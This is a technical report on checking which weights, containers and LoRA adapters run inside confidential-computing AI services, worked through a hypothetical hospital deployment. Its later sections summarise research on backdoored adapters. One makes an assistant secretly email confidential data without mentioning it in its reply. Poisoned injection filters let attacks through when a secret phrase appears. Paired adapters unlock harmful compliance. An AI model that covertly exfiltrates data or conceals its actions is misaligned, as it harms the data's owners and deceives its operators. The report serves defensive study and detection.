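Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it was exploring designs in which other parties validate the trusted code and run independent key servers. For example, a bank could hold the key to its own prompts and release it only to loaders whose source it had checked. Signer and verifier would then be different organisations. But the bank's approval would cover only the loader and its signing rule, so Anthropic could keep signing new programs without the bank's approval. To control those programs, the bank would need its own list of approved program hashes, or a loader that required a second signature from an auditor.

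Other companies already divide the roles. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a model owner that sends encrypted weights to a customer's own data centre and lets a key broker release the key. This protects the model's owner from the machine's operator. The documentation of Cohere, another AI company, describes a proxy in the customer's own systems that verifies the evidence before any prompt leaves. The proxy checks evidence from AMD machines directly and evidence from TDX machines through Intel's verification service. Cohere's *Security Model* lists Cohere itself among the parties that should not be able to read prompts.

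Anthropic's customers have since gained control of some keys, but not these. Anthropic requires 30 days of prompts and replies to be kept for its most capable models. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it began rolling out in November 2026, a business can keep them in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that Anthropic's software scans this data periodically and that the company cannot read it when an alert comes up. The customer's keys protect stored records after the model has answered, but give the customer no control over which loader, program or weights handled the prompt. Metz also reports that OpenAI is testing a service that would hide prompts from OpenAI while its models process them.

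## Tinfoil and dstack-capsule: fixing the contents by hash

The company Tinfoil serves openly available AI models from confidential VMs and rents such VMs to customers. Its measurement depends on the exact weights, whereas Anthropic's loader reports the same measurement whichever model it runs. Tinfoil thus applies hash pinning to the whole machine. A verifier can use the expected measurement to check which model files the machine can read, but each new model requires a new measurement and a restart.

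### From the weights to the measurement

The processor cannot measure weights that arrive after boot. Tinfoil (2026) gets round this by measuring two other things: the expected hash of the weights, and the code that will check the weights against it. Tinfoil's documentation sets out the chain:

1. A packing tool called Modelwrap downloads one exact version of a model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and writes it into a read-only disk image. It builds a hash tree over the image, and the root of the tree becomes the commitment to the weights.
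2. The service's owner copies the root hash into a configuration file, `tinfoil-config.yml`, which also lists every container image by its SHA-256 digest.
3. The hash of this file goes into the kernel command line, a line of settings that Linux receives when it starts.
4. The processor measures the firmware, the kernel and the command line.
5. During boot, the VM compares the configuration file on its disk with the hash in the command line. It then attaches the weights, using the root hash from the file.

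For the hospital's radiology model, the relevant part of the file could look like this, adapted from the sample in Tinfoil's *Model weights*:

```
models:
  - name: "radiology"
    repo: "hospital/radiology@<commit>"
    mpk: "<root hash>_<data size>_<identifier>"
containers:
  - name: "inference"
    image: "registry.example/server@sha256:<digest>"
    command: ["--model", "/tinfoil/mpk/mpk-<root hash>"]
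```

Changing one bit of the weights changes the root hash, and therefore the file, the file's hash, the command line and the measurement. The file also contains the inference server's start command, so shortening the context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once) would change the measurement too if the owner sets the window there. Tinfoil built the system partly because a busy provider can quietly serve a compressed model or a shorter context window.

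Tinfoil's *Updating* shows a command that changes an environment variable on a running service without a new release, so the published measurement presumably stays the same. An owner should therefore put anything that affects the model's answers in the file itself. Customers can also attach encrypted disks that keep data between restarts. The measurement does not cover these disks, and the operator could restore an older copy, so a hospital that stored its adapters there would no longer have them fixed by hash.

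### Checking weights as the server reads them

The cloud company still controls the disk, so the VM has to check what it reads. Tinfoil uses dm-verity, the Linux feature that also protects container layers on Azure. dm-verity divides the disk image into 4,096-byte blocks and computes a 32-byte hash of each. A block can hold 4,096 / 32 = 128 hashes, so each level of the hash tree is about 128 times smaller than the one below.

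The sample configuration in Tinfoil's documentation is for a version of Google's Gemma with 62.6 GB of data, or 15,277,999 blocks. Their hashes fill 119,360 blocks. The hashes of those blocks fill another 933, and the next two levels of the tree take 8 blocks and 1 block. The hash of that last block is the root. When the inference server reads a piece of the model, the kernel hashes the data block and checks it against the tree up to the root, computing at most five hashes. If any hash doesn't match, the server gets a read error instead of the data. The tree takes up 493 MB, or 0.79% of the data, which agrees with the 0.8% that Tinfoil measured.

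dm-verity normally stores its own settings, such as the block size, on the disk it checks. Since an attacker could edit these, Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026), the code's published documentation, describes software that ignores them and works out every setting from fixed constants and attested values.

| Model | Size | Time to build the image and tree |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 5 seconds |
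| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 4 minutes 5 seconds |
| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 13 minutes 25 seconds |

In the same tests, reading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer with the checks. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the checks no longer affect speed. Tinfoil expects Linux 6.19 to reduce this slowdown because its version of dm-verity reads about 35% faster.

Tinfoil argues that a signature on the model files would not be enough, because a malicious host could change the disk after the signature check. Li and colleagues' service avoids this by using only the bytes it has already checked. The hash tree lets a loader avoid holding a second copy of a 554 GB model in memory, but a signer could also sign the root of a tree, which is roughly how Azure's fragments work. Hash pinning and a signer policy can both detect tampering, but they differ in who has to approve a new file.

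### Replacing one adapter

Suppose the hospital runs its base model and 40 adapters on Tinfoil and retrains the radiology adapter. Tinfoil documents the procedure for whole models, but Modelwrap can pack any local model folder, so the procedure should also work for an adapter.

1. The hospital packs the new adapter and gets a new root hash. This should take seconds, since Gemma 3 270M is about the size of a large adapter.
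2. A member of staff replaces the old values in `tinfoil-config.yml`, and a colleague merges the change.
3. Someone starts the release workflow, a script that GitHub runs on its own machines. It creates a version tag, computes the new measurement, signs it and publishes the release.
4. Nothing has changed on the running service yet. An administrator has to select the new release.
5. A new confidential VM boots with the new command line, checks its configuration, attaches the weights and starts the inference server.
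6. Clients fetch the new expected measurement and connect.

Step 5 takes the longest because the new VM has to load the base model too, even though only the adapter has changed. If a service uses one GPU, the old version can keep running while the new one starts, but only if the same host has another GPU free. Otherwise, Tinfoil refuses the update. A service that uses eight GPUs takes up the whole host, so the old version has to stop first, and the service is unavailable until the new version is running. Tinfoil's sample configuration gives an inference server up to 30 minutes to start before failed health checks count against it.

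If restarting an eight-GPU service takes 15 minutes and each department releases on its own day, the 480 releases a year would cause 120 hours of downtime. Releasing all 40 adapters together once a month would reduce this to three hours, but a department might wait weeks for an improvement. Without attestation, ordinary Kubernetes clusters can avoid these restarts. In the Gateway API Inference Extension's *adapter rollout* guide, an operator adds the new version to a list and the running servers load it.

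### Who may change the pin

In step 6, the laptops received a new reference value without anyone at the hospital typing it in. The client software downloads a signed bundle containing the expected measurement, checks the signature and a proof that the bundle is in a public log, and compares the measurement with the one from the hardware. The GitHub workflow signs the bundle. Sigstore's certificate authority issues the workflow a short-lived certificate after GitHub confirms the workflow's identity, so no one has to store a long-lived signing key.

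The machine therefore enforces a hash pin, but the client applies a signer policy, which accepts any measurement signed by the right workflow in the right repository. Whoever can change the configuration and run that workflow can change the pin. For the hospital, this means everyone with permission to merge changes and publish releases, as well as GitHub, which runs the script.

A customer can choose a stricter rule. Tinfoil's overview of verification describes four kinds of reference, which its command-line tool and one of its software libraries support in a beta version:

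| Reference in the client | What it accepts | After a new adapter release |
|---|---|---|
| `hospital/ai` | Any current release from this repository | Connects without an update |
| `hospital/ai@v1.2.3` | Only the release with this tag | Refuses until someone changes the tag |
| `hospital/ai@sha256:<digest>` | Only the release with these exact contents | Refuses until someone changes the digest |
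| `hospital/ai@v1.2.3@sha256:<digest>` | Only a release that matches both | Refuses until someone changes both |

The client treats an older release as current if it has a "freshness witness", evidence that by default can be at most seven days old. If nobody renews the witness for the release with the March radiology adapter, laptops should stop accepting it within about a week. This resembles the minimum version in Azure's fragment rules, except that the hospital would not have to raise a number. The time limit also restricts Tinfoil's ability to hide a newer release using the servers that pass release data to clients, which could withhold a release but cannot forge a signature.

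Customers of Tinfoil's own inference service verify the model only indirectly, through a router that runs in its own confidential VM and passes each request to a machine running the chosen model. The router's code contains a fixed table that assigns each model name to a repository. According to Tinfoil, the router finds the latest release in that repository, checks its bundle and compares the measurements. Tinfoil could therefore publish new weights in the same repository without changing the result of the customer's check of the router. The router does provide a list of the releases and measurements it currently accepts, which customers can read over the verified connection.

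The latest-release rule would keep out the March file, but it gives power to anyone who can decide which release counts as latest. Tinfoil's update tool labels a new release "latest" on GitHub by default, and Tinfoil instructs customers in its documentation not to change the label when they roll back to an older version.

*Supply Chain Security* (Dai, 2026) explains how Tinfoil protects its repositories. Only employees can merge code, every account needs two-factor authentication, and GitHub prevents anyone from changing production branches directly or replacing existing tags. Tinfoil also pins the third-party scripts in its workflows by commit hash, because attackers have moved version tags to malicious code. The article covers the client software, which matters as much as the measurement because an attacker who altered the client could remove the measurement check. It leaves the images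 that run in the confidential VMs to a later article.

Tinfoil requires the repository to be public, so anyone can read the configuration file and its history and see when a root hash changed. For a public model, they can also run Modelwrap on the same version from Hugging Face and compare the root hashes. Tinfoil freezes the packing rules under numbered versions so that a later rebuild gives the same hash.

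### Attesting each pod separately with dstack-capsule

dstack-capsule, which engineers at Phala and the phone maker OPPO presented in June 2026, avoids restarting the VM when a workload changes. It runs many Kubernetes pods in one confidential VM and gives each its own evidence.

dstack-capsule separates the stable software from the changing workloads. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* rejects recording every pod in a runtime register because pods come and go constantly, so a verifier would need the VM's whole history to interpret the register. The hospital's register had the same problem when it held 480 adapter hashes.

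During VM setup, a program called the agent records its own configuration and public key in RTMR 3. Kubernetes then starts the system components that need special privileges, such as the storage and network drivers. Next, the cluster triggers what the developers call a privilege fuse. The agent writes a permanent marker, stops adding to RTMR 3, and after that refuses any pod that asks for privileged access. The hardware does not lock RTMR 3, but a later entry would change its value, which the verifier would detect.

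After this point, the agent identifies each pod by a SHA-384 hash of its specification, which includes its images, commands, environment variables and storage. It first converts the specification to a standard form, so that two files with the same content but different spacing give the same hash. When a pod asks for evidence, the agent computes:

report_data = SHA256(user_report_data, pod_uid, pod_spec_hash, workload_id)

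The result goes into the 64-byte field that software can fill in a TDX attestation, and the processor signs it together with the registers. The pod supplies the first value, which can contain the verifier's random number, and the agent supplies the others. The agent gets the calling pod's identity from the Linux kernel, so a pod cannot impersonate another. In a test with a forged identifier, the agent ignored it and used the real one.

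The verifier checks Intel's signature, compares the registers for the operating system with approved values, checks RTMR 3 against its event log, and recomputes the field from the pod specification it expects. It should also look for the fuse in the event log, because a VM that is still setting up accepts privileged pods.

| Test | dstack-capsule | Confidential Containers |
|---|---|---|
| Time to start a pod (mean of 5 runs) | 6.25 seconds | 8.85 seconds |
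| Extra memory for each idle pod | About 2 MB, after 793 MB for the shared system | About 2,075 MB |
| Idle pods on a 64 GB machine | 86, when Kubernetes reached its own limit | About 30 |

Producing the evidence took about 24 milliseconds, including about 7 in the hardware. RTMR 3 kept the same value while the developers started 20 pods.

The memory figures are of little use for estimating what AI services would need, because the test pods did nothing but sleep. If the hospital gave each of its 40 adapters its own pod, every pod would need its own copy of the base model, which would take far more memory than 2 GB. The paper also leaves attested GPUs to future work, so the system is not yet ready for large models.

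For adapters, the pod hash has two gaps. It covers the text of the specification, so an image named only by a tag could change without changing the hash, unless the agent looks up the digest first. It also doesn't cover an adapter that the server downloads itself, because that adapter is not part of the specification. The hospital could close the second gap by putting the adapter's hash in an environment variable and having the server check the file against it. With dstack-capsule, a new adapter would then need a new pod but not a new VM, though the laptops would still need the new pod hash.

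The pods also share an operating system, so a break-in is more serious than in Confidential Containers, where each pod has its own VM. The processor signs whatever the agent puts in the field, so an attacker who took over the agent after the fuse could obtain valid evidence for any pod specification while the registers still showed the original agent. The developers add several layers of isolation, including separately encrypted storage for each pod, and plan a formal proof of the protocol. Changing the agent itself requires restarting the VM and measuring everything again.

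### Recording later changes with Trust Alchemist

dstack-capsule depends on TDX's runtime registers, which AMD's SEV-SNP lacks. Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues (2025), in *Full Trust Alchemist*, built a system for AMD machines that measures changes after boot in software. It starts from the same idea as Tinfoil. The kernel command line holds hashes of the file system and the initial policy, and an early boot program checks both. The measured system contains three programs:

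- The enforcer applies policies to the VM and its workloads.
- The recorder logs what happens, such as the hash of a file or a change of settings.
- The reporter signs parts of that log for a verifier. Its public key is in the hardware attestation, so the verifier can trace the signature back to AMD.

The researchers protected the log with eBPF, a Linux feature for running small, checked programs inside the kernel. One program allows only the enforcer to load or change eBPF programs. Another blocks every process except the enforcer from the folder containing the logs and policies.

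Workload owners can send new policies while the VM runs, but they have to sign their requests, and the VM checks the signatures against certificates installed during setup. Here too, a pinned system relies on trusted signers, so a verifier needs to know who holds the certificates and can therefore change the policies.

The early boot check took 2.63 seconds on a 2,641 MB file system. Signed evidence about a small workload, 12 files totalling about 92 KB, took about 12 milliseconds, of which hashing the files took 0.55 milliseconds. At that rate, a 200 MB adapter would take a little over a second to hash, though hashing speed on small files poorly predicts speed on large ones.

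Logging every file with Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture added much more overhead. It slowed builds of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, by 3.4% with 8 builds running at once and by 58% with 64. The slowdown reached 62% for the Linux kernel. A narrower eBPF program, which logged only the source repositories and versions that each build used, added almost no overhead, largely because it recorded far less. It would miss a malicious file that came from anywhere else. An inference server opens few files compared with a software build, so full logging might slow it less, but the paper leaves machine learning workloads to future work.

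They also ruled rollback attacks out of scope. If the cloud company loaded the March radiology adapter, the recorder could log its hash, but someone would still have to compare that hash with a list of current files.

Tinfoil's clients rely on GitHub to run the release workflow honestly. The build experiment suggests that the hospital could instead run that workflow inside a confidential VM with a recorder. The laptops could then check hardware evidence of which source code and tools produced the new measurement, but they would still need a rule about whose source code to accept.

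### Secret weights and private images

The hospital will not publish its adapters because they contain traces of patient records. The configuration file still shows their root hashes, so a clinic that uses the service can check that it gets the same radiology adapter every day. Tinfoil presents this as a benefit for owners of private models, who can also encrypt the disk image and release the key only to an attested VM. But a matching hash is not evidence that the adapter is good. If the adapter was already dropping the word "no" when the hospital packed it, the pinned version will keep the same fault.

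The same limit applies to private container images, where it affects privacy as well as quality. Tinfoil lets customers keep their source code and images private as long as the configuration gives the image's digest. A clinic could then verify that the program reading its prompts has not changed since yesterday, but could not find out whether the program keeps copies of them.

An outside test can add evidence about behaviour. In June 2026, Tinfoil (2026) described work with Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, on evaluating a company's secret weights. The auditor brings the test questions and the code, the company brings the weights, and both go into a confidential VM. The auditor gets the results and proof of what ran, but never sees the weights. If that proof includes the root hash, a clinic could match the tested adapter to the one it uses. The result would cover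 only the auditor's questions, and each of the 480 releases a year would need its own test.

### An urgent fix under a pin

Suppose the hospital has pinned the release's exact digest on 300 laptops. It discovers the "no fracture" fault at 9:00 on a Friday and has a corrected release ready by 10:00. By noon, 280 laptops have the new digest, and the other 20 are switched off until Monday.

If the hospital replaces the service at 10:00, no laptop can use it until that laptop receives its update. If the hospital waits until every laptop has the new digest, the faulty adapter stays in use until Monday. The sensible choice is to switch at noon, although 20 laptops will refuse to connect on Monday morning until they update. Any key server that checks releases must also approve the new release, or the corrected service will start without its secrets.

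With the plain repository reference, all 300 laptops would accept the corrected release as soon as it was running, but they would accept a malicious one just as quickly if an intruder gained control of the repository. The hospital could reduce the delay by using the repository reference on the laptops and keeping the strict digest on one key server, which its staff can update in a minute. An intruder's release would still start but would not receive the key to the encrypted adapters.

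## Signed LoRA adapters: what a signature says about a fine-tuned file

If the hospital's loader accepted any adapter that the hospital had signed, the corrected radiology file could have gone into the running service at 10:00 on Friday, with no restart and no change on any laptop. The laptops would then rely on the signature for any assurance about the file. A signature normally shows only that the holder of a certain key released these exact bytes, and an adapter with a valid signature can still change a model a great deal.

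### The arithmetic of an adapter

A language model consists largely of tables of numbers called weight matrices. At each step, the model multiplies its input x by a matrix W. An adapter supplies two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then behaves as if W had become:

W' = W + BA

Here is a made-up example with a 3 by 3 matrix and an adapter of rank 1:

```
W =  2  0  1      B =  1      A =  0  1 -1
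     0  3  0           0
     1  0  2           2

BA = 0  1 -1      W' = 2  1  0
     0  0  0           0  3  0
     0  2 -2           1  2  0
```

For the input (1, 2, 1), the base matrix gives (3, 6, 3) and the adapted one gives (4, 6, 5). The server can compute the adapted output without building W'. It computes Ax, which is 1, multiplies B by that to get (1, 0, 2), and adds the result to (3, 6, 3). Since W doesn't change, the server can keep one copy of the base model and use a different adapter for each request.

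The reduction is small here, from nine numbers to six. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, it is from 16.8 million to 131,072. *LoRA Adapters for LLMInferenceService*, a guide from the Kubernetes model-serving project KServe, gives typical sizes of 50 to 500 MB for an adapter and 10 to 100 GB for a full model, and a time of 1 to 5 milliseconds for switching adapters between requests.

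Most tools also multiply BA by α/r, where r is the rank and α is set in a configuration file separate from the weights. With r = 16 and α = 32, the factor is 2. Anyone who edits α to 64 doubles the adapter's effect without invalidating a signature that covers only the weights file.

### Loading an adapter into a running vLLM server

vLLM is a widely used open-source inference server. An operator can list adapters when starting it, or can set the variable `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING` and send a request like this one later, as vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* explains:

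```
POST /v1/load_lora_adapter
{
  "lora_name": "radiology",
  "lora_path": "/adapters/radiology/v4",
  "load_inplace": true
}
```

The last line replaces the existing adapter and keeps its name. A laptop that requests `radiology` before and after the replacement may get two different models. The documented request has no field for a hash or a signature. vLLM can also fetch adapters itself through a plugin called a resolver. When a client requests an unknown model name, the server looks for an adapter of that name in a local folder or on Hugging Face. vLLM's developers say remote downloads are insecure and not meant for production.

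vLLM's developers have strengthened their warnings about runtime loading. Their earlier documentation called it "risky" in production because users may take part in managing adapters. The current text restricts it to "an isolated, fully trusted environment", and vLLM's *Security* states that it "is not a secure operation". The developers advise operators who need it to let only trusted administrators reach the two endpoints that load and unload adapters.

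vLLM's optional API key protects those two endpoints but not `/update_weights`, which can change the model's own weights. An operator who relies on the key alone may therefore guard the adapters and leave the base model open.

The cloud company cannot read a confidential VM's memory, but it still carries the VM's network traffic. If vLLM's port is reachable from outside, an administrator with the API key (or anyone, if the hospital set no key) can load an adapter without changing the launch measurement. The hospital's loader should therefore be the only program that can reach the port. It would copy the adapter into protected memory, check it there, record its hash and only then send vLLM a load request with the path of the checked copy.

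Red Hat's September 2026 article *LoRA backdoor threat* goes further and tells customers never to set the variable in production. It recommends naming approved adapters when the server starts, which brings back the restarts. The article describes its sample path, which ends in `approved-v1.2.3`, as pinned by digest, but the path is only a name, so something else has to compare the file's hash. However, AIBrix, a system that runs vLLM on Kubernetes, lists the variable as a prerequisite in its guide *Lora Dynamic Loading*.

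### The OpenSSF signature format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for model signatures in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe one signature that covers a whole folder. For the radiology adapter, it would work like this:

1. The signing tool hashes every file in the folder, including the weights and the configuration file that contains α.
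2. It writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash.
3. It signs the manifest and stores the result in a separate file, so the adapter itself does not change.
4. The loader checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

The signature file has three layers, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. The innermost is a manifest, written as an in-toto statement, a common format for claims about software. An envelope holds the manifest and its signature, and a Sigstore bundle around the envelope adds what a checker needs to verify the signature.

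A signer can use an ordinary key pair, a company's own certificates or Sigstore. With Sigstore's keyless method, the signer logs in through an identity provider and receives a short-lived certificate, much as Tinfoil's release workflow does. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log. Signing with a plain key pair doesn't require a log entry, so a hospital that wants to notice misuse of its key has to consider logging when it chooses a method. The hospital could also run a private Sigstore instance to keep staff identities out of the public log.

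Anyone verifying a Sigstore signature has to specify the identity they expect. The sample command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes both the claimed identity and the identity provider. The hospital's loader might require `release@hospital.example`, confirmed by the hospital's own login service. If it accepted any valid Sigstore signature, it would accept adapters from anyone who can log in to an identity provider Sigstore supports.

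The loader should also refuse files that are absent from the manifest, and hash everything the server will open. A flaw in vLLM before version 0.22.0 could make the server load code, image processors or extra weights from a different revision than the one the operator had pinned, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-47155*. Operators could therefore serve unreviewed files while believing the whole model had been reviewed. OSV's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026) rates the flaw 6.5 out of 10.

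Adoption is partial. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the format, describes NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle as "actively adopting" it, a phrase that could mean anything from running a pilot to signing every model. Hugging Face, the largest source of public adapters, is not among its examples. If a hub signs files on its uploaders' behalf, the signature identifies the hub, not the person who trained the adapter.

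Among attested systems, Confidential Containers checks signatures on container images, Azure checks them on policy fragments, and Anthropic's design checks them on accelerator programs, while Tinfoil checks root hashes. None of them documents checking OpenSSF signatures on adapters. The hospital would have to write that check itself and put it inside the measured image so that a verifier could read it.

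### Who released it, how they made it and what it does

Suppose the hospital signs the March radiology adapter, which sometimes drops the word "no" from "no fracture". The signature is valid and the file is exactly the one the hospital released, but the adapter still has this fault.

A provenance record would also identify the base model, training data, script and machine the hospital used to make the file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a format for such records. In a GitHub issue about AI supply chains, the developer ralphbean distinguishes SLSA records from model signatures and asks how the two should refer to each other. Maruseac and colleagues planned to add training data sources, model version and hardware to the signature format, but in 2025 the field for such additions was not yet in use.

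With a provenance record, staff who discover the fault in April can find the March training set and check whether a bad batch of reports caused it. They can also list every other adapter trained on that batch. But the record is a signed claim, and the signer can lie or faithfully record poisoned data. An outsider who cannot see the private reports learns only the hash of the recorded training set.

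Evidence about behaviour has to come from running the model. An evaluation record could show that the adapter, used with a named base model, kept the word "no" in 4,990 of 5,000 test reports. That is evidence about those reports and perhaps similar ones, but much weaker evidence about whether the adapter has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains something the attacker chose.

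### Poisoned adapters that pass ordinary tests

Red Hat's article repeats a demonstration by the security company Origin. Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small open model, on about 200 synthetic examples. The assistant answers normal questions from a drug company's researchers. When a prompt contains confidential compound data, the assistant also emails that data to an outside address without mentioning it in its reply. Kaplan used a fake email tool, so no message left the machine.

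Red Hat trained its version on 270 examples, 130 of them poisoned, in about six minutes on one consumer GPU. The adapter was 35 MB, with 8.8 million parameters, or 1.75% of the model. Red Hat loaded it into a running vLLM server and tried two harmless prompts, which gave normal results, and two confidential ones, which triggered the email. Unloading the adapter restored the original behaviour.

Four prompts are enough to show that the attack is possible but too few to estimate its success rate, and Kaplan reports no rates for his own adapter. He cites earlier work, including *LoRATK*, which found that an attacker can train one backdoored adapter and merge it with many useful ones, and that the merged file keeps both behaviours. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that repeated the experiment, found that merging changed accuracy on the useful task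 by about one percentage point or less.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured the effect more closely. Lelle's adapters turned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model into a filter that labels prompts as harmless or as prompt injection, meaning text that tries to override a model's instructions. The poisoned adapters made the filter label any attack as harmless if it contained a secret phrase. The clean training set had 546 examples.

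| Poisoned examples added | Accuracy on the ordinary test | Attacks that got past the filter with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.7% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| 25 | 95.7% | 100% |
| 50 | 94.8% | 100% |

The ordinary test had only 116 prompts, 60 of them attacks, and each row comes from a single training run. Even so, the adapter with 25 poisoned examples scored the same as the clean one, so a release process that checks accuracy would have signed both. A larger model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, was easier to poison, and 15 examples were enough to make the attack reliable.

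The harm a poisoned adapter can do depends on what the server lets the model do. The hospital's adapters write summaries and have no email tool, so the one in Kaplan's demonstration could not send anything, but it could still put a false sentence into a summary.

### Detecting a backdoor

Red Hat argues that nobody can find such a backdoor by scanning the file, and that further training cannot remove it unless someone knows which behaviour to remove. It recommends restricting what can load and watching what the model does. Kaplan, whose company sells software that watches actions, reaches a similar conclusion. The advice is sensible, but the measured results are more mixed than either article suggests.

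Lelle tried two kinds of scan on 34 adapters. One ran each adapter on prompts with various added phrases and looked for unusual changes in its answers. It separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly when the added phrases resembled the secret one, and otherwise caught 83 to 87% of poisoned adapters with no false alarms. With a different secret phrase, one of the scan's two statistics failed completely.

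The other scan looked only at the weights and also scored a perfect 1 on the small model. On the 7-billion-parameter model, its score fell to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing, because random differences between training runs outweighed the signs of poisoning.

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* reports 97% accuracy for a scan of 500 adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 100 of them poisoned, with false alarms on fewer than 2% of the clean ones. That is about 15 errors, of which fewer than eight can be false alarms, so the scan probably missed at least seven poisoned adapters. At the same rate, it would raise up to nine false alarms a year on the hospital's 480 adapters, which staff could investigate.

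The hospital's adapters all share a base model, a rank and a training method, so unlike a public hub, it could calibrate a weight scan on its own past releases. The calibration would fail if someone had been poisoning the hospital's training data from the beginning.

A server can also look for triggers while it runs. *LoRAScan* (2026) checks for spikes in Ax, the intermediate result in the arithmetic above, across 75 adapters and five models. On a DeepSeek model, the backdoors produced their behaviour on 86 to 100% of triggered prompts without the detector, depending on the task, and on 0 to 5% with it. In the same comparison, further fine-tuning reduced the rates to between 2 and 10%, which weakens Red Hat's claim that retraining cannot help. The retrained adapter is a new file, though, and needs its own tests and signature.

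These experiments used triggers that the researchers had planted themselves. An attacker who knows which scan the hospital uses can test an adapter against it before submitting the file.

### 821 configurations from 40 approved files

So far each request has used one adapter. Suppose the emergency department wants its own adapter and radiology's to apply together. The server adds both products to the base matrix:

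W' = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

A server that has 40 approved adapters and may merge any two has 821 possible configurations: the base model alone, 40 single adapters and 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. A loader that checks each file's signature accepts all of them. If all 480 signed files from the past year remain valid, the number rises to 115,441, including unwanted pairs such as two versions of a radiology adapter.

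The number of possible configurations depends on the server. vLLM currently allows only one adapter per prompt when it applies adapters automatically to images or audio. If the same limit holds for every request, 40 adapters give 41 configurations, counting the base model alone. The count is higher when the loader adds adapters together, or when someone merges one into the base weights and then loads another on top.

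Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, shows that two adapters can be harmless alone but dangerous when loaded together. Ding tested pairs of adapters, one for writing style and one for mathematics, on three open models. Both adapters did their advertised jobs. With either adapter alone, the models complied with 0% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, according to an automatic judge. With both loaded, they complied with 98 to 100%, and the requests needed no special phrase. A second judge put the rate with both loaded at 80 to 91%.

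The results were weaker on HarmBench, a harder set of requests not used in training. According to the second judge, compliance was 1 to 11% with one adapter and 48 to 69% with both. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so an ordinary quality check would not reveal the problem. A weight scan did not clearly separate the colluding adapters from harmless ones.

Ding also paired each colluding adapter with an unrelated coding adapter. The Llama model then complied with 16.4% and 4.3% of harmful requests, compared with 16.0% for the coding adapter alone. The effect needed the matching partner, which suggests that two adapters from independent, honest sources are unlikely to produce it by accident, although the harmless coding adapter alone had raised the rate from 5.6%. The realistic danger is one supplier who provides both files, perhaps as a recommended set.

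For a public hub with 10,000 adapters, testing all pairs would take about 50 million tests. Groups of three or more adapters could also collude, and Ding considers it infeasible to test every combination. The hospital has only 780 pairs. If one safety test takes ten minutes, testing them all takes 130 hours on one machine, and replacing a single adapter creates 39 new pairs. Testing every pair each month is possible but tedious, and most of the pairs have no use.

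### Approving the whole configuration

The hospital could instead approve only the combinations it has tested. Each approval would be a short file:

```
{
  "server": "sha256:<image digest>",
  "base_model": "sha256:<root hash>",
  "tokenizer": "sha256:<hash>",
  "adapters": [
    {"manifest": "sha256:<emergency>", "scale": 2.0},
    {"manifest": "sha256:<radiology>", "scale": 2.0}
  ]
}
```

The loader builds the same file from what it is about to use, hashes it and checks whether the hash is approved. It has to sort the adapters first, because adding B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ in either order gives the same matrix, apart from rounding, but the two orders would give different hashes.

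If the hospital needs the base model, the 40 single adapters and three pairs, it approves 44 configurations and the loader refuses the other 777. When the hospital retrains the radiology adapter, it has to test the new version alone and in each approved pair that contains it. The rule also blocks a changed α, the wrong tokenizer and a different base model. It cannot block a backdoor in an approved configuration, or a harmful pair that the hospital approved after testing each adapter only separately.

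The hospital can pin the list of hashes in the measured image or sign each configuration file. Pinning requires new reference values whenever the list changes, which signing avoids. A signature on a configuration file also covers a tested combination rather than an individual component. However, old signed configurations would still load, as old adapters do, unless the rule also restricts their age.

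### Narrower permissions for one adapter

A signer policy can approve a signed adapter for only some purposes. Along with the adapter's manifest, the hospital could sign a statement that limits where and when the loader may use the adapter, and the loader's measured code would enforce those limits.

| Restriction | What the loader compares | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| One base-model hash | The base weights it has already checked | Use on a model for which nobody tested the adapter |
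| One tenant | The authenticated identity behind each request | One clinic using an adapter trained on another's records |
| One evaluation result | The test team's signature and the required score | Release of an untested file |
| An expiry date | A trusted source of the time | Use of a file that the hospital has stopped renewing |

AIM Engine, AMD's software for serving models on its GPUs, already has a version of the base-model rule. According to AMD's *LoRA Adapters*, each adapter specifies one parent model, and the service won't start if the models don't match. Each service also sees only the adapters declared for it, in a read-only folder. The adapter identifies its parent by reference to an entry in the cluster, not by a hash, so anyone who can change the entry can change what the adapter runs on. For the hospital, that would be the cloud company, which the policy is supposed to restrain.

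Tenant rules have to apply to every request, since one server may hold adapters for several clinics. *Enable secure LLM inferencing over protected enterprise content with access-controlled LoRA adapters*, by Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues, describes an example built at IBM. A gateway checks the user's role, then picks a suitable adapter from those the role permits. If a database expert asks about mainframes, the gateway falls back to the base model. The reply always carries the base model's name, so the user cannot tell from it which adapter answered, though the server's logs record this. In an attested service, the gateway would have to run inside the confidential VM, because otherwise the cloud company could send requests straight to vLLM naming any adapter.

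An evaluation result is useful only if it identifies the tested files. As in *Attestable Audit*, the statement should tie the score to a hash, here one that covers the whole configuration. Red Hat suggests that the tests include inputs that look confidential and prompts that should never trigger a tool, because Lelle's poisoned filter would have passed a test of accuracy alone.

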